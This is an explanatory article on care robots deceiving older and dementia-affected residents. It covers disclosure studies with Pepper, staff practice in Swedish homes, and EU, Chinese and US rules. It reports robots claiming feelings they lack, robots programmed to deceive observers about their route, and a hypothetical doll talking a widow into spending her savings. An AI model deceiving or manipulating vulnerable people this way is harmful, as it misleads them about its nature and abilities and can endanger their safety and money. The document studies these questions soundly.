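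Swedish guidance is strict about being truthful with patients about what a robot can do. For *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues interviewed 93 staff at 13 nursing homes, and about two thirds of the interviews covered robots. Despite the guidance, only a few of the care workers said they always explained that the robotic cats and dogs were robots. One of them, an assistant nurse, introduces the cat to one resident at a time, says "it's a robot that looks like a cat" and invites the resident to stroke it. She said she might have to do this several times a day. Most of her colleagues thought that constant repetition was unworkable.

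### Experiments with more candid robots

A maker might worry that a robot will lose influence if it is open about being a machine. Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues investigated this with the humanoid robot Pepper as an exercise coach in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (2021).

In their first study, 92 people did a mock exercise session in a laboratory and could stop whenever they liked. Some met a Pepper that said it was pleased to meet them, and others met one that claimed to share their tastes in exercise. Both groups did more repetitions than people who met a neutral Pepper. The researchers then explained why such behaviour might count as deceptive and asked participants for their opinions. Only 3 of the 52 people who had met a friendly Pepper found its behaviour unacceptable. Of the 24 people who met the neutral Pepper, 9 found even its behaviour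 deceptive but acceptable.

The researchers had not expected some participants to object that Pepper appeared to monitor their movements when it could not really do so. One complained that the robot had been friendly but had not told them they were doing the exercise wrong. For someone recovering from a hip operation, like Rosa, believing that a robot will notice a bad movement is more dangerous than believing that it is pleased to see her.

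In the second study, 121 people watched online videos of three versions of Pepper coaching an actor who played a patient with arthritis. The emotive version claimed to have feelings. The open version said that people had built and programmed it, and that the patient's therapist would be impressed, instead of claiming to be impressed itself. The third version only gave the exercises.

On a scale from 1 to 5, viewers rated the emotive version of Pepper 4.02 for likeability, the open version 3.87 and the plain version 3.31. For trustworthiness, they rated the three versions 3.80, 3.77 and 3.52, and the small difference between the emotive and open versions could easily be due to chance. Sixty-seven viewers found the emotive version the most motivating, and 41 chose the open one.

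However, the viewers did no exercise themselves. Unlike the emotive robot, the open one mentioned its programming and did not claim to have feelings, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Hardly anyone thought that any of the three robots was deceptive, so the videos could not show whether openness corrects a false belief. Winkle and colleagues also note that none of their participants were vulnerable adults. They suggest letting users choose how human the robot acts. That would suit Anthony Niemiec, but someone else would have to choose for a resident who thinks the robot is alive.

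There is little evidence on whether knowing about the pretence prevents attachment. In the retirement-village study by van Maris and colleagues, the three people who called Pepper emotionally deceptive all scored medium or high on attachment to it, so noticing the deception had evidently not kept them from becoming attached. But nine of the 14 participants scored medium or high, so three participants picked at random would all have scored that high about 23% of the time.

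The effect of disclosure may depend on what a robot discloses. *Should robots display what they hear?* describes two studies of the same medical robot. People felt more comfortable with the robot and trusted it more when it announced what it was about to do, such as coming closer. The later study suggested that revealing its real capabilities and inner workings might interfere with the interaction.

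The clearest sign that disclosure can reduce comfort comes from written messages. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they realised a message came from AI. Knowing that the comfort comes from a machine may matter less to someone holding a warm robot seal than to someone reading a sympathetic letter.

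### What a notice would have to say

The fourth British principle of robotics, as Sharkey and Sharkey quote it, is that robots' "machine nature should be made transparent", but it doesn't specify to whom. A care home that buys Paro knows it is a robot, but a resident who holds it may not.

The British standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, tells designers to avoid deception through a robot's behaviour or appearance and to be open that it is a robot. Winkle and colleagues note that the standard neither defines deception nor explains why it is wrong. The standard also tells designers to avoid unnecessary anthropomorphism, but accepts it for limited purposes that society approves of, which might well include comforting people with dementia.

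Telling someone "This is a robot" would also correct only some mistakes. They could still be unaware that a person is operating the device, or think that its feelings are real. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaches for older adults, mentions a concern that some older people may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home. Someone with this fear may already know that it is a robot.

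### What the laws cover

The table shows which rules apply to a furry robot that doesn't speak, such as Paro or a Joy for All cat, and which apply to a talking companion, such as ElliQ or Hyodol.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Furry robot that does not speak | Talking companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| British fourth principle and BS 8611 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, exploiting vulnerability | In force since February 2025 | Only if it counts as AI and significant harm is likely | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
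| EU AI Act, disclosure | In force since August 2026 | Perhaps, if it counts as AI | Yes, unless its nature is obvious |
| Chinese rules on human-like interaction | In force since July 2026 | No | Yes |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes, but it needs a notice only if it could pass for human |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | No | Probably, if it remembers its user and asks about feelings unprompted |

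Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so a company cannot defend itself just by saying it meant well. A robot doll that talked a confused widow into spending her savings on it would be a clear case, but a robot seal that calms her for 15 minutes would not.

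Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, at the latest when they first interact with it. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left this one in place. Makers need not give notice if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Most people would find it obvious that ElliQ, which looks like a lamp, is an AI system. But under the Act's preamble, makers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them, and it would be hard for a company that sells robots to dementia wards to argue that they are not.

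This article suits robotic pets poorly. The Act defines AI systems partly by their ability to infer from their input what to do. Paro, a $6,000 robotic seal, adapts to how people handle it, so it may qualify, but a $160 robotic cat that purrs whenever someone touches it probably does not. The Act could then require a notice for the seal but not for the cat, although residents mistake both for live animals. A notice at the first meeting would also do little for a resident who forgets it before the next one.

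Article 50 also requires a care home to tell residents if it uses a robot to infer their feelings from their faces or voices. This rule could cover a robot that learns from smiles.

China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating in order to interact emotionally with people, so they cover a talking doll but not a robot seal that only cries. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI, and to remind them if they seemed to be becoming too dependent. Providers also had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and could not simulate an older user's relatives. This ban would have stopped a company from answering Nora in her dead husband's voice. Regulators often change drafts after consultation, so the final text may differ.

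California's law covers chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship with them. It exempts simple voice assistants, but not devices designed to become companions. The operator must say that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A reasonable person would not mistake a talking doll for a human, so its maker probably does not have to tell a woman with dementia that it isn't one, even if she believes it is.

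New York requires the notice whether or not anyone would be misled. The operator must tell users at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, that they are not communicating with a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. ElliQ's active users in the state spend about 23 minutes a day with it in total, so the three-hour reminder would rarely apply to them. The daily notice is more useful for someone who forgets. But a grandmother who feels guilty about leaving her Hyodol at home could still feel guilty after being told every day that it isn't human.

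These three laws therefore deal with machines that people might mistake for humans. Care home residents more often mistake a machine for an animal, and the law in Europe may cover only the more sophisticated robotic pets.

### Who is responsible for a harmful deception

Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects on people and society, whatever the deceiver intended, and accept that some of it is harmless or even beneficial. They argue that robots cannot be responsible for deception. When researchers reported that their robots had deceived an observer about which route they had taken, a programmer had written that behaviour by hand. They also hesitate to blame users, because people have little choice about responding to a machine that seems to need them. In their view, designers, programmers and sellers are partly responsible for any harmful deception they should have foreseen. Their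 examples include advertising that credits Cozmo, a small toy robot, with "real emotions".

Care homes belong on this list too. Redmalm and colleagues describe one home where staff gently tossed robotic cats into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to want company. No manufacturer designed this trick. If a home buys the cats and gives its staff no guidance, it seems fairer to blame the managers than an assistant nurse who found that the trick worked.

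Sharkey and Sharkey want makers to prove that a robot is safe, as drug companies must for a medicine. They would ban robots for sensitive uses, including the care of vulnerable older people, until there was convincing evidence that the robots improved wellbeing. A quality mark could show that a robot had passed ethical checks, and the Foundation for Responsible Robotics has piloted one based on eight principles, including privacy, transparency and wellbeing. Sharkey and Sharkey also propose laws to stop robots that pose as friends from using what people say to sell them things, and to make any sharing of that information explicit.

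The default ban might be too strict for robotic pets. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves cite evidence that Paro, a robotic seal, can improve people's health and wellbeing, but Kim and Jeon rated the evidence on social robots as low or very low in certainty, so a strict assessor could keep Paro out of care homes. A home could still buy a plush seal without approval, although a resident might mistake that for a live animal too. The ban makes more sense for talking companions, which can give bad advice, collect private information and encourage people to spend money.

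### The comfort that disclosure might remove

The robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz has suggested that the law should require robots to remind people continually that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and worry that it could stop robotic pets from relieving some people's anxiety. One assistant nurse in the Swedish study called such repetition "cruel". She compared lifting the fur to show a resident the battery slot to insisting on explaining the special effects to the person next to you in a cinema. The comparison is slightly unfair, since people in a cinema know that they are watching a film.

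Saying nothing can also hurt people. Another assistant nurse described a resident who had received a robotic cat as if it were alive. The resident noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet, then looked more closely, realised it wasn't a real animal and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" Anyone who can still work out that the animal is a robot should be told at the start, because it is unlikely to keep comforting them once they find out.

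The objection to strict disclosure is stronger for people who cannot work out that the animal is a robot. Some residents in the Swedish homes became stressed because they felt they had to respond whenever a robot barked or meowed, so staff muted the robots or switched them off. One woman, whose robot cat was always switched off, praised it for being calm and never making a fuss, and kept water and cat food for it in her room. Reminding her every day that it is a robot does not seem to protect her from any harm.
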